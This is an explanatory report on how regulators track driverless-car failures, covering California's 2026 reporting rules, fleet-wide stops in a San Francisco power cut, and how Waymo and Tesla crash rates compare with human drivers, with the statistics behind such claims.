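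In August 2023, days after the commission allowed Cruise to run a commercial service around the clock, Cruise cars blocked emergency responders and froze at intersections, and one collided with a fire engine. The DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit at the time, so it persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet voluntarily. Activists caused some of the stops that year, having found that they could immobilize a car by putting a traffic cone on its hood. The DMV knew about immobilizations only from social media and the news, and had no reports that would have distinguished these stops from software failures.

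San Francisco's transport agency, SFMTA (2025), described more recent cases in a letter to the DMV. Firefighters reached an overturned car near a freeway on-ramp and found as many as five or six driverless cars lined up close to it. They couldn't tell from outside whether the cars would stay still, so they put up barriers to protect themselves and the injured. In other cases the city waited up to 90 minutes for a company's staff to arrive. Police motorcyclists escorting dignitaries have resorted to stopping one motorcycle in front of each driverless car. Officers also report that driverless cars often pull around them when they try to close a lane, which SFMTA says is difficult to document. These reports give only the city's side and no totals, but they come from people who were at the scene.

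Self-driving cars were still interfering with first responders in July 2026, when NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, called on companies to stop it, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). He said fire crews are "not bringing extra people to drive the vehicle off".

Unnecessary braking came to regulators' attention differently, because it sometimes does cause a crash. NHTSA investigated Cruise after several rear-end collisions and complaints that its cars braked inappropriately hard. It closed the investigation in August 2024, after Cruise recalled its software to fix the fault. If the driver behind fails to stop in time in one of every 200 cases of unnecessary braking, the crash files will omit the other 199. The one they include will look like any other crash in which a human driver rear-ended a robotaxi.

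### When a whole fleet stops

On December 20, 2025, a power cut in San Francisco disabled traffic signals. The California State Assembly reports that Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo 31 times to get cars moved, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. The mayor eventually contacted Waymo's chief executive to demand that the company clear its cars from the streets.

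If 1,593 stops were spread evenly over a year, a large city might hardly notice the four or five a day. These stops did far more harm because they happened close together, when the fire and police departments were already busy. The annual rate of stops per mile would be the same in both cases.

Human drivers also make mistakes at dark traffic signals, but mostly not the same mistake at the same moment. If five drivers each have a one in 1,000 chance of freezing at such a signal, independently of each other, the chance that all five freeze is one in a million billion. Five robotaxis with the same software face nearly the same scene, so if one freezes, the others probably will too. Even if each robotaxi also has a one in 1,000 chance of freezing, the chance that all five freeze could be close to one in 1,000.

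The cars may also share a limited number of remote staff. In a fleet of 1,000 cars, for example, each car might need help once every ten hours, and each request might take two minutes to resolve. Ten staff could then handle 300 requests an hour, three times the normal demand. But if a power cut made 500 cars request help at once, the last car would wait 100 minutes, even if no more requests came in. A company that plans its staffing from average demand will have too few people in this kind of emergency.

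Shared software also has an advantage, because one correction can reach every car. Waymo has updated its fleet to better handle traffic signals that have lost power. But that update deals with power cuts, and the next simultaneous failure may have another cause, such as a flood, a lost phone network or a faulty update.

### What California now requires

California's April 2026 rules replaced disengagement reports with several new kinds of data. The California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* covers testing permits, and its *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* covers deployment permits.

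| What companies report | Threshold | Testing with a safety driver | Driverless testing | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immobilizations | A driverless car stops in an active travel lane, can't continue, and someone must retrieve it or drive it, on the spot or remotely | Not required | Monthly | Quarterly, for Levels 4 and 5 |
| System failures | A malfunction prevents the ADS from driving reliably, and the person in the driver's seat takes over in response | Monthly | Not required | Quarterly, for Level 3 |
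| Hard braking | The ADS brakes at more than 5 m/s² for at least 0.5 seconds and sheds at least 3 m/s (about 7 mph), where the speed limit is 35 mph or higher | Monthly | Monthly | Not required after the permit application, which covers the previous 12 months |
| Mileage | All miles in automated mode on public roads, for each vehicle | Monthly | Monthly | Quarterly |
| Police notices of noncompliance | An officer observes an alleged traffic violation and issues a notice | Within 72 hours of receipt, or 24 if the officer marks it as a priority | Same | Same |

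The monthly duties began in late August 2026, 120 days after the rules took effect. The first quarterly reports cover July to September. For privately owned cars, companies can leave out the time and place of a stop or failure.

Parts of the new system are clearly better than the old one. Companies must report the time of each immobilization and system failure, and its location to within about 11 metres, whereas the disengagement form didn't even include the city. They can no longer leave out a system failure because a simulation predicted that it would have ended harmlessly. The DMV also receives mileage for commercial fleets, so it can calculate how often their vehicles are immobilized. It did not adopt SFMTA's request to break down the mileage by county and large city, so freeway miles can still make a company with a poor downtown record look better.

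When companies report a system failure, they choose its cause from a list that includes construction and the actions of other road users. This suggests that the DMV expects companies to report some difficult scenes as well as broken parts. But the definition requires a malfunction, and a company may say that software that misjudges a few cones is working as designed.

A bigger gap is failures in which a driverless car keeps moving. For example, the three Waymo cars that drove into the closure on Highway 101 didn't hit anything. If they drove out unaided, there was no immobilization, and Waymo's deployment permit doesn't require braking reports or system-failure reports for its Level 4 cars. Only a police notice would have put the event on record automatically.

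The new rules let the DMV fill such gaps by demanding information after a credible report from an agency, the public or a "publicly accessible" platform. It can ask for every incident of the same type, the software version and the repair. A passing motorist's video can therefore formally start an inquiry, but this relies on someone filming the event.

### Stops that remote assistants resolve

On a plain reading, a stop is not an immobilization if it ends because a remote assistant gave the car advice, since nobody has retrieved the car or driven it. So if the robotaxi at the water main blocks the fire engine for 20 minutes, then receives advice and drives off by itself, its operator can leave the stop out of its reports.

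The reporting form makes this less clear, because companies have to say how the car left the lane, and one option is that it moved on a command from a remote assistant. One company could infer from that option that such stops count, while another relies on the definition and reports none. Their totals would then differ for reasons unrelated to their cars, as happened with disengagements.

In December 2025, two days before the power cut, SFMTA warned the DMV that a car could wait 10, 20 or 30 minutes for remote help without its operator considering it unable to continue, because the draft rules set no minimum duration for a stop and no deadline for responding to a car's request for help. The final rules did not add either one.

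The California State Assembly presents the power cut as an example of immobilization, but also says that the Waymo cars ultimately completed their trips and returned to their depot. Any car that did so without a human driving it, in person or remotely, would fall outside the definition of immobilization. Many stops like the 1,593 in this power cut might therefore go unreported in another one.

The DMV had a reason to keep the definition narrow. A car that pauses for 15 seconds while an assistant confirms that it may pass a delivery van has not failed in any important sense, and counting every such pause would make the serious stops hard to find. A minimum duration would separate brief pauses from serious stops better than the method of rescue does. The Assembly's figure counts stops of two minutes or more, so companies could evidently report on that basis.

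Other terms leave room for judgement too. SFMTA asked who decides whether a lane is "active", and whether the apron of a fire station counts when no engine is using it. Companies must also state whether their car interfered with an emergency scene, though the firefighters there could judge that better. The agency described a recent incident in which driverless cars came too close to an emergency scene, and their operators then said the cars couldn't move because the responders were too close to them.

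The form covers simultaneous failures only when several cars from one company block a lane within 50 metres of each other. This would include a cluster like the one at the overturned car, if the cars met the other conditions. In a power cut, cars stuck at neighbouring intersections would often be too far apart to count. An analyst could still find the pattern from the times and coordinates, but only among stops that the company had reported.

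Since July 1, 2026, operators of light driverless vehicles have had to answer emergency officials within 30 seconds and order their cars out of an emergency zone within two minutes of a request. The two-minute limit applies to sending the order, not to clearing the zone. When companies apply for a permit, they certify that they can meet these standards, but they don't have to report how often they meet them. SFMTA had asked for monthly figures on response times, which would have shown whether a 53-minute hold was rare.

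### Braking on city streets

The 35 mph floor excludes most of the city driving that robotaxis are known for. SFMTA objected that San Francisco, where California's automated driving was concentrated, has virtually no roads with a limit that high. In one set of 736 reported crashes, 504 (68%) happened where the limit was 25 mph or lower. The share below the floor is at least that large, because the floor also excludes roads with a 30 mph limit. These figures count crashes, not miles, and the mileage reports don't record speed limits, so they don't show exactly how much urban driving the floor excludes.

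The California DMV justified the rule by arguing that unexpected braking is more likely to cause a collision on faster roads. It also worried that reports of harmless or sensible braking would mislead the public. For example, a table of hard stops would count against a car that correctly braked hard for a child. But this concern applies at any speed, and cars meet the most pedestrians and cyclists on slow city streets. Either its permit or the speed limits would be enough to exempt a commercial robotaxi in San Francisco from braking reports.

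Companies must state what kind of object the software perceived when it braked, and one of the choices is "no recognized object". An engineer looking for cars that brake for nothing would miss many cases if she checked only those entries. If the software mistakes a cloud of steam for a truck, the company will report that the car braked for another vehicle. The form has no field for what was really there, although the DMV can ask for the camera footage.

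The threshold could also affect how companies program their cars. A car travelling at 35 mph needs about 25 metres to stop if it brakes just below the limit of 5 m/s², but only 17.5 metres at 7 m/s². If a company capped braking to avoid reports, its cars would need the longer distance even in an emergency. This would be reckless and might soon lead to more crashes.

A more plausible risk is that companies make the software wait until it is surer of what it sees. Suppose a test fleet brakes hard for 100 clouds of steam in a month and stops gently for 10 real obstacles. The company has 100 events to report, all caused by steam. If it makes the software wait half a second longer, the cars may ignore the steam, but at 35 mph they travel another 7.8 metres before reacting to a real obstacle and have to brake harder. The company then reports 10 events instead of 100, although its cars have less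 room to stop for real obstacles.

That change isn't necessarily wrong, since needless braking can also cause rear-end collisions. Whether it makes the fleet safer depends on how dangerous the two kinds of event are, which the count doesn't measure. The form records the distance to the object and the closing speed when braking began, so the DMV could check whether a fleet with fewer events was also reacting later. The monthly reports are too new to show whether any company has changed its software in response.

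### Notices of noncompliance

In September 2025, police in San Bruno watched a driverless car make an illegal U-turn but couldn't issue a ticket because there was no driver. Since July 2026, officers have been able to issue a notice to the company for such a violation. News reports often call this a ticket, but it carries no set fine, and the California State Assembly found it unclear what the DMV would do with a notice. By contrast, a human driver who collects enough tickets loses their licence. Safety researcher Phil Koopman doubts that a fine of several hundred dollars would mean much to a large company. He told Rodriguez (2026, *Driverless cars can now get citations*) that what happens afterwards is what matters.

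Of the new measures, only these notices begin with a record made outside the company. That makes them valuable, but a notice issued after a traffic stop might never reach the California DMV. The officer leaves it in the car or gives it to a company employee, and the company forwards it. The officer doesn't have to send the DMV a copy. The company's deadline starts when it receives the notice, and the DMV acknowledges that a company that never receives one has broken no rule. Notices issued without stopping the car are safer because copies must go directly to both the company and the DMV.

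The number of notices will also depend on how easy they are to write. SFMTA wanted a form with mostly tick boxes, like the one officers use for human drivers, and warned that officers might have to return to the station to finish a written narrative. A city may have fewer notices because its robotaxis break fewer traffic laws or because its police have less time to write them. Officers are also unlikely to see every violation, such as a robotaxi illegally passing a school bus. SFMTA asked the DMV to collect citations from speed cameras and other automatic systems, which don't need an officer present, but the final rules don't require companies to report them.

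### The federal effort

NHTSA announced in July 2026 that it would develop national requirements for how automated vehicles behave on the road. It plans to identify "behavioral competencies", the things a car must be able to do, and write tests for them. Morrison told Bloomberg that a manufacturer should be able to know "with certainty" whether its vehicle passes. When he spoke, NHTSA had not proposed a rule and still had to ask the public and the industry for comments. It aims to finish before President Trump's term ends in January 2029.

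A test of whether a car makes way for a fire engine would address a failure that can't be recorded under the federal crash order, and it would give smaller companies a clear target. But a fixed test covers only situations that its designers thought of, and a company can tune its software to pass. A car that pulls over correctly for a fire engine on a test track might still stop beside an overturned car at an on-ramp, along with five other cars running the same software. Tests of single cars would reveal little about these group stops, or about how long a remote assistant takes to answer when the whole fleet needs help.

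NHTSA is also working to remove design rules written for human drivers. In June 2026 it proposed dropping the requirement for a manual brake pedal in driverless vehicles, which would help Tesla introduce its Cybercab. San Francisco's first responders sometimes clear a blocked street by driving a robotaxi away, with help from the company's remote staff. They couldn't do that with a car that has no pedals or steering wheel, so they would depend even more on how quickly the company responded.

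## Comparing crash rates with human drivers

In its July 2026 study, *Rise of the machines*, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) counted 16 crashes of driverless Waymo cars in 2023 that an ordinary driver might have reported to the police, and 47 in 2024. But the cars drove more than four times as far in 2024, so their crash rate per mile fell by about a third. Someone who saw only the counts could have concluded that the cars were getting worse.

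### Two counts and two distances

A crash rate is a number of events divided by exposure, which for vehicles nearly always means distance:

*crash rate = crashes ÷ miles driven*

To compare the crash rates of a self-driving fleet and human drivers, researchers need a crash count and a distance driven for each. The comparison is fair only if both counts cover the same kinds of crash and both distances cover the same kinds of driving.

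Crash counts for self-driving cars and human drivers are hard to compare. Until June 2025, companies had to report almost any crash to NHTSA, however minor, while most human crash data come from police reports. By one NHTSA estimate, over half of human drivers' crashes go unreported, as do about a third of those with injuries. The human benchmark therefore depends heavily on the data source. For the San Francisco area, the institute calculated 2.4 police-reported crashes per million miles. Cruise relied on studies of human ride-hail drivers in the city that gave one crash per 15,414 miles, or 65 per million. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) notes that some assumptions behind that figure were not conservative. A robotaxi fleet with ten crashes per million miles would have about four times the human crash rate on the first benchmark and a rate about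 85% lower than humans on the second.

"Tow-away" can mean different things for automated and human-driven vehicles. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found 791 federal reports of crashes in which only the automated vehicle needed towing, against 159 in which only the other party's vehicle did. Damage alone doesn't explain the difference, because automated vehicles are mostly the ones struck while standing still. A company will tow a car that can't resume automated driving, even if a person would have driven it home.

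Comparisons can also mislead when they count crashes for human drivers but crashed vehicles for the fleet. Waymo's national figures for 2022 show about 5.9 million police-reported crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A fleet that crashed exactly as often as the average driver would look over 70% worse if its crashed-vehicle rate were compared with the human crash rate.

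The miles being compared also need to come from similar roads. A fleet that stays off freeways needs a human benchmark that excludes freeway miles. Crash rates also vary between areas of the same city. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems* describes a fleet whose early testing in San Francisco took place in areas where the human crash rate was below the county average. After its commercial launch, the fleet drove in areas where the human crash rate was over 30% above that average. The fleet's own crash rate could therefore have risen without any change in its software.

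Robotaxis are also newer than the average car, and newer cars have better safety equipment. Robotaxis often drive with nobody inside to be hurt.

### The missing mileage

No US rule makes every company publish how far it drives, and only Waymo has published enough for outsiders to calculate reliable rates.

NHTSA's proposed *ADS-Equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program* (2025), known as AV STEP, would have given the agency more information about these fleets. Companies that volunteered to join would have had an independent assessor examine their safety cases. They would also have sent NHTSA regular reports, plus extra ones after certain events, and the agency would have published much of what it received. In return, companies could have sought exemptions from vehicle standards written for human drivers. NHTSA stressed that admission to the programme would not be an assurance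 of safety.

NHTSA withdrew its proposal for a voluntary programme on June 26, 2026. Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) summarises the reasons. The agency had wanted to oversee a substantial share of automated driving, but the comments suggested that few companies would join. The carmakers' trade group thought the burden of reporting would outweigh the benefits for most applicants. The National Safety Council wanted the programme to be mandatory, which was a good objection because a company with a poor crash rate could have chosen not to join.

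Researchers can partly make up for missing mileage by using how often a fleet's vehicles are struck from behind as a stand-in for exposure. If being struck depends mostly on how much a vehicle is on the road, the ratio of times striking to times struck shows how prone a fleet is to hitting others. Human drivers as a group have a ratio of 1, because every two-vehicle rear-end crash has one striking vehicle and one struck vehicle. Jang calculated a ratio of 0.12 for driverless vehicles in the more severe rear-end crashes, or about one strike for every eight times struck.

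Scanlon and colleagues, who all work for Waymo, doubt that this method suits automated driving, because the software may also change how often a car gets struck. Waymo's cars do get rear-ended less often than human drivers, which supports their objection. But if Waymo's cars are struck less often, the ratio understates Waymo's advantage, because the number of struck cars underestimates how far the fleet drove. The method is a useful check on companies that don't publish mileage, though it can't show how often their cars crash.

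### The institute's study

Eric Teoh and two colleagues started with 1,692 federal reports on crashes between July 2021 and December 2024. Removing duplicates and updates left 977 incidents. They dropped 239 because the car wasn't on a public road, a person was driving, or the event wasn't something most people would call a crash, such as a parking barrier coming down on the car. They dropped two more because the narratives were too incomplete to judge, which left 736 crashes. They still counted a crash as automated driving if a safety driver had grabbed the wheel to avoid an imminent collision.

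The researchers then read each narrative and asked, "Would a reasonable person have reported this incident to police?" They ignored the cost of damaged sensors and the company name on the door, because an ordinary car has neither. The question accounts for both the reporting threshold and underreporting. At least two of the three researchers had to agree on an answer, and all three discussed any crash where that didn't happen. They answered "yes" for 80 crashes and "maybe" for 79, and counted all 159 as police-reportable.

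Waymo's cars were in 89 of these crashes, 64 of them in driverless operation. Cruise's were in 50 and Zoox's in 10, but the researchers couldn't calculate rates for those two companies without mileage. For human drivers, they used 901,525 police-reported crash involvements over about 222 billion miles in the same four urban areas. They left out freeways because Waymo's driverless cars didn't use them at the time.

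| Area | Waymo's driverless miles, millions | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate per million miles | Human rate per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |
| All four | 50.0 | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

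The Austin result is very weak evidence because it is based on only two crashes. More than 40% of the human miles were driven in Los Angeles, compared with only a tenth of Waymo's, which could have skewed the overall comparison. Weighting each area's human rate by Waymo's mileage there adjusts for this difference and gives a human rate of 3.84 crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate is still 67% lower.

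San Francisco matters more, because Waymo drove a lot of miles there and had a much smaller advantage over human drivers. The human benchmark covers the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo drove mainly in the denser city itself, so the benchmark is probably too low for the streets Waymo used. In Phoenix the benchmark may be too high, because Arizona's threshold for reporting damage was $300, compared with $1,000 in California and Texas. The researchers did not adjust for either problem.

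Per mile, Waymo's cars had 61% fewer side-impact and angle crashes than human drivers, 77% fewer sideswipes and 85% fewer single-vehicle crashes. Their rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower. Crashes with cyclists were the only type with a higher rate, by 19%, but there were only three of them.

### How much depends on the coding

The researchers call the subjective coding perhaps the main limitation of their study, and it greatly affects the result. If they had counted all 372 driverless Waymo crashes in their sample, Waymo's rate would have been 7.4 per million miles, 83% higher than the human rate. Counting only the 25 definite "yes" cases would have made it 88% lower than the human rate.

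However, Waymo's advantage would disappear only if the researchers had wrongly rejected about 139 of the 308 driverless Waymo crashes they judged not reportable. That seems unlikely, because the federal form showed some police involvement in 16% of all the crashes they rejected, compared with 42% of the "maybe" cases and 68% of the "yes" cases. If 16% of the rejected Waymo crashes should have been counted, Waymo's rate would still be about 44% lower than the human one.

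Jang offers another check, using a language model to code the same kind of narratives by written rules. The model classified 26.8% of crashes as reportable or possibly reportable, compared with the institute's 21.6%. If the count of Waymo's driverless crashes rose in the same proportion, its advantage would shrink from 68% to about 61%.

Both methods depend on what the companies chose to write. Federal forms listed a police agency in 512 crashes in Jang's data. The model classified 240 of those as not reportable, nearly always because the narrative didn't mention the police. Its output also tended to follow the companies' framing. Of 26 crashes in which the recorded point of contact showed that the automated vehicle had struck the other party, the model identified only seven. People reading the same narratives may do better, but the companies' framing could influence them too.

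The institute's researchers proposed changes that would make most of this reading unnecessary. NHTSA could mark one main record for each crash, forbid companies from blacking out whole narratives, and replace phrases such as "minor damage" with standard codes. The form could use the same crash types and injury scale as police databases, record who or what was driving just before impact, and separate remote driving from remote assistance. Most importantly, companies would have to report their monthly mileage by location, with driverless and supervised miles listed separately.

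In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, said the results show these cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale". He added that the current system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously.

### Waymo's figures and the insurance claims

Waymo published its latest comparison in September 2026, covering 271.3 million driverless miles to the end of June.

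| Outcome | Waymo, crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in Waymo's own car | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% lower |

Waymo avoids the problem of scratches by focusing on crashes that cause injuries or deploy airbags, which companies must report and which are easier to identify in police data. Waymo (2025) narrowed its public page to the most severe outcomes in June 2025, though it still offers the figures for minor crashes as a download. It counts a serious injury only after obtaining a police report that confirms the severity, so the newest cases may be missing for a while.

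Waymo also raises the human injury benchmark because it assumes people don't report 32% of injury crashes. Without that adjustment, the benchmark would be about 2.6, and Waymo's injury crash rate would still be 74% lower.

The adjustment for location has a larger effect. Waymo starts with crash data for each county and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. Its human injury benchmark for San Francisco is 6.71 crashes per million miles, more than five times the institute's 1.27. The 32% adjustment raises the benchmark by less than half, so most of the gap must come from other choices, probably mainly the area covered. Waymo reports an injury crash rate 90% below that of human drivers in San Francisco, while the institute's injury figures put it 76% below. Comparing Waymo's full injury count with the institute's low benchmark is unfair to Waymo, but its rate would still be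 47% lower.

Waymo's researchers had published the method in peer-reviewed papers. Kusano and colleagues found 55% fewer police-reported crashes and 80% fewer injury crashes than with human drivers over 7.1 million miles, as Jang summarises. Their later paper, on 56.7 million miles, found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries and 96% fewer intersection crashes, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. The advantage has always been smallest in rear-end collisions. In the latest data, Waymo had 88 rear-end crashes with injuries, compared with the 169 it would expect from human drivers.

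Insurance claims offer a measure that doesn't depend on the federal reports. Swiss Re, which insures insurers, worked with Waymo to compare Waymo's cars with human drivers on third-party claims, which people make against whoever they hold liable. Over 3.8 million miles, Waymo had 76% fewer claims for property damage and none for injury. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes the follow-up, which covered 25.3 million miles in four cities and found 88% fewer property claims and 92% fewer injury claims.

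That study also tested the effect of vehicle age. Waymo had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims than drivers of cars from model years 2018 to 2021. These figures imply that drivers of the newer cars had about 14% fewer property claims and 20% fewer injury claims than the whole driving population. Vehicle age does bias the comparison, but far too little to account for Waymo's results.

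| | IIHS | Waymo | Swiss Re and Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | Crash that a reasonable person would report | Injury or airbag deployment | Third-party insurance claim |
| Unreported human crashes | Coders remove automated crashes that people wouldn't report | Upward adjustment for injuries only | Claims on both sides |
| Place | Urban areas without freeways | County data weighted towards Waymo's service areas, without freeways | Zip codes |
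| Vehicle age | No adjustment | No adjustment | Separate benchmark for newer cars |
| Who did the work | IIHS, with its own money | Waymo's staff | Staff of both companies |

Insurance claims are also an imperfect measure because they depend on who seems liable, whereas the institute and Waymo count crashes regardless of fault.

Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues (2024), in *RAVE Checklist*, propose common rules for such studies, with 15 recommendations about validity, openness and interpretation. Researchers should match both crashes and exposure between the automated and human data, and be cautious about using minor crashes to predict severe ones. Where they can't remove a bias, they should prefer one that makes the automated system look worse. The team behind the checklist came from Waymo, Cruise, Swiss Re, the institute and several universities.

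One recommendation is to report crashes per mile rather than miles per crash, because the same difference in miles per crash can correspond to different reductions in crash rate. Suppose one fleet averages 1 million miles per crash where people average 750,000, and another averages 500,000 where people average 250,000. Both fleets drive 250,000 more miles per crash than people do, but the first has 25% fewer crashes per mile and the second has 50% fewer.

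### What the critics dispute

The institute paid for its own study and made its own judgements, but it relied on Waymo's mileage and narratives. Two of the study's researchers had also written the RAVE checklist with people from the industry, and Waymo's page quotes a senior institute official praising the company's openness. None of this makes the study wrong. Waymo publishes the crash identifiers and mileage behind its figures, so others can repeat the calculations. But outsiders can't check the mileage itself, and in their June 2026 letter to NHTSA, the two senators complained that no rule requires anyone to verify a company's safety statistics.

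Missy Cummings, an engineering professor and former NHTSA adviser who has long been sceptical of the industry's claims, also used the federal reports to assess safety in a 2023 study. Scanlon and colleagues cite it among several such studies and warn that the order's reporting threshold doesn't match that of any available database of crashes by human drivers. Any result from these reports therefore depends on how the researcher adjusts for the mismatch. Using the institute's 372 unfiltered crashes, for example, can easily make the same fleet look worse than human drivers.

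Philip Koopman has argued that the legal test should be whether an attentive, unimpaired driver would have avoided the crash. That is a higher standard than the average human crash rate, which includes crashes by people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. The institute agrees that a lower crash rate than human drivers have doesn't by itself make a system safe, but it considers both comparisons legitimate. Waymo replies that its comparison measures the effect on existing traffic, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. It has tested its software against a model of such a driver in simulation.

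Koopman's standard is reasonable for judging a particular crash. The average human driver is the better benchmark for deciding whether robotaxis reduce injuries on a city's streets, because robotaxis mostly replace ordinary drivers rather than ideal ones.

Empty cars are another point of dispute. In the institute's study, 31 of the 64 driverless Waymo crashes involved a car with nobody in it. Of those, 81% had no recorded injury, compared with 55% of the crashes with someone on board. Jang studied how often the more severe crashes injured someone, rather than how often cars crashed, and found an injury in 66% of crashes with human drivers but only 28% of driverless ones. The driverless share rose to 44% when Jang counted only occupied cars, so empty cars explain about 42% of the gap.

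Waymo answers that it counts injuries to anyone in a crash, including pedestrians and people in other cars, and that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside. Its advantage over human drivers is as large in airbag crashes as in injury crashes, so empty cars can't explain most of it.

If a robotaxi drives an empty mile for every mile with a passenger, each passenger trip carries the crash risk of two trips. Nearly half of Waymo's driverless miles in recent California data were empty. If the same was true during the institute's study, Waymo had roughly 2.5 crashes per million passenger-carrying miles. That is still nearly 40% below the human rate, compared with 68% below when all miles are counted. This comparison is fair if robotaxis replace private cars, but harsh if they mainly replace taxis, which also drive empty.

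Quartz (2026) reports two further objections from analysts. The first is that Waymo drives only on urban roads it has already mapped, which limits where the results apply. The second is that catastrophic crashes are too rare to judge from its mileage so far. This concerns deaths far more than injuries, for which Waymo now has plenty of data.

### Tesla's claims for supervised driving

Tesla makes equally bold claims for its Level 2 system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised). Its chief financial officer reportedly called a car using the system "10x safer" than one driven by a person, and its board chair repeated the figure to shareholders. Chief executive Elon Musk later showed a chart, based on a revised method, with a figure of 85% fewer crashes, which is equivalent to about seven times safer.

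Senator Markey's office set out the main objections in the June 2026 letter, drawing on an investigation by Reuters. Tesla had compared crashes in which its own cars' airbags deployed with federal data on crashes in which a vehicle needed towing, even though federal data on airbag crashes were available. The towing category includes many milder crashes. Tesla had also compared its cars with all vehicles on US roads, which are much older on average. It counted a crash against the system only if the system was on at impact or within five seconds before, while the federal order uses 30 seconds.

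An invented example shows how these choices add up. Suppose human drivers have 100 tow-away crashes over some distance, and airbags deploy in 50 of them. A carmaker's system has no effect on safety, so its customers would also have 50 airbag crashes over that distance if they drove average cars. Their cars are newer, so they have only 40. A five-second window misses four of those, leaving 36. The carmaker can compare those 36 with the 100 tow-away crashes and advertise 64% fewer crashes than human drivers, although its system hasn't prevented any.

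In its safety reports, Tesla has described the five-second rule as conservative because it includes some crashes in which the driver had already taken over. A shorter window is defensible, since a crash 25 seconds after a takeover may have nothing to do with the system. But when a system creates a dangerous situation, the driver may take more than five seconds to recover or crash. Tesla could publish counts for both windows.

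The count may also omit severe crashes whose data never reached Tesla, a problem Koopman raised in his November 2025 review of a new version of the safety report.

Unlike robotaxi figures, Tesla's figures cover a human and a machine driving together, so even better data wouldn't show how safely the software would drive alone. Tesla drivers also choose when to use the software. If they switch it off in heavy rain or at confusing junctions, the hardest miles count as human driving. The fairest comparison would be with new cars of similar quality, driven by people on the same types of road, counting crashes in which an airbag deployed for both groups.

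The size of Tesla's claimed benefit depends heavily on the mismatches in its comparison, whereas Waymo's advantage remained under several different benchmarks, including some chosen by people outside the company. None of this shows that Tesla's system is dangerous or that it fails to reduce crashes.

### When crash reports become evidence of safety

Lin and colleagues argue that records collected for compliance aren't automatically suitable for evaluating AI systems. A recorded event may not measure the ability in question, as when a low disengagement rate is treated as evidence of safe driving. The records may omit exposure, such as miles driven, or the claim may extend to roads where the system never drove. Companies may also differ in what they detect and report. Finally, the company with the best data usually has an interest in the outcome, while independent researchers often lack the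 data they need.

They propose an "evaluation contract", which starts with the claim someone wants to make and then states what evidence would support it. For the claim that Waymo's driverless cars crash less than people on city streets, the contract would have to specify which crashes count, whose miles, on which roads, and who can check them. The institute did much of this after the fact. Three of its researchers read hundreds of narratives to turn reports from a defect-reporting system into a fair comparison for one company.

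Lin and colleagues offer a framework but no new measurements, so they don't show how such a contract would work in practice. Their most useful advice is to decide what to record before deployment. If a company never logged how many miles its cars drove empty, in the rain or on 25 mph streets, nobody can later use its crash reports to work out crash rates for those conditions.

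## How much a number of safe miles can prove

A company can log every mile and crash and still have driven too little to support a claim about safety. California now requires 50,000 miles of testing before a light vehicle can move to the next kind of permit. A fleet that drives that far without a crash could plausibly have a true crash rate many times the human rate.

### The rule of three

Suppose a fleet has an average of λ crashes per mile, and each crash happens independently of the others. The number of crashes in n miles then follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events. The chance of exactly k crashes is

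*P(k) = (λn)^k × e^(−λn) / k!*

and the chance of none at all is

*P(0) = e^(−λn)*

The higher the crash rate, the less likely a clean record becomes. Statisticians usually draw the line at the rate that would give a fleet only a 5% chance of finishing n miles without a crash:

*e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05) / n = 2.996 / n, or about 3 / n*

By the rule of three, if a fleet drives n miles with no events, the 95% upper bound on its event rate is about 3/n per mile. A fleet with a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of driving that far without an event. This doesn't mean that the true rate has a 95% chance of being below the bound.

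The rule assumes that the crash rate stays constant, that crashes are independent, and that the company records all of them. Using the bound as a forecast also assumes that future driving will resemble the test. Independence is doubtful when cars share software, because three cars that make the same mistake at one road closure are closer to one event than to three.

### California's mileage requirements

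The table applies the rule to California's minimum distances for each phase of testing, assuming no crashes. The last column uses the 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles that the IIHS calculated for human drivers.

| Vehicle | Miles per phase | Upper bound, crashes per million miles | Compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-speed vehicle | 10,000 | 300 | 74 times |
| Light vehicle | 50,000 | 60 | 15 times |
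| Heavy truck, all miles | 500,000 | 6 | 1.5 times |
| Heavy truck, California miles only | 100,000 | 30 | 7 times |

A light-vehicle fleet would need about 740,000 crash-free miles to bring the upper bound on its crash rate down to the human rate, or 1.25 million if the benchmark is the lower San Francisco rate. Carmakers sometimes accept 50% confidence for individual components, and even by that standard the fleet would need about 170,000 crash-free miles.

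A crash-free record over 50,000 miles barely distinguishes a good fleet from an average one. A fleet that crashed exactly as often as human drivers would have an 82% chance of driving that far without a crash, and one with Waymo's much lower rate would have a 94% chance. The record is even weaker evidence in the first phase, when a safety driver is there to prevent crashes, because it reflects both the software and the driver.

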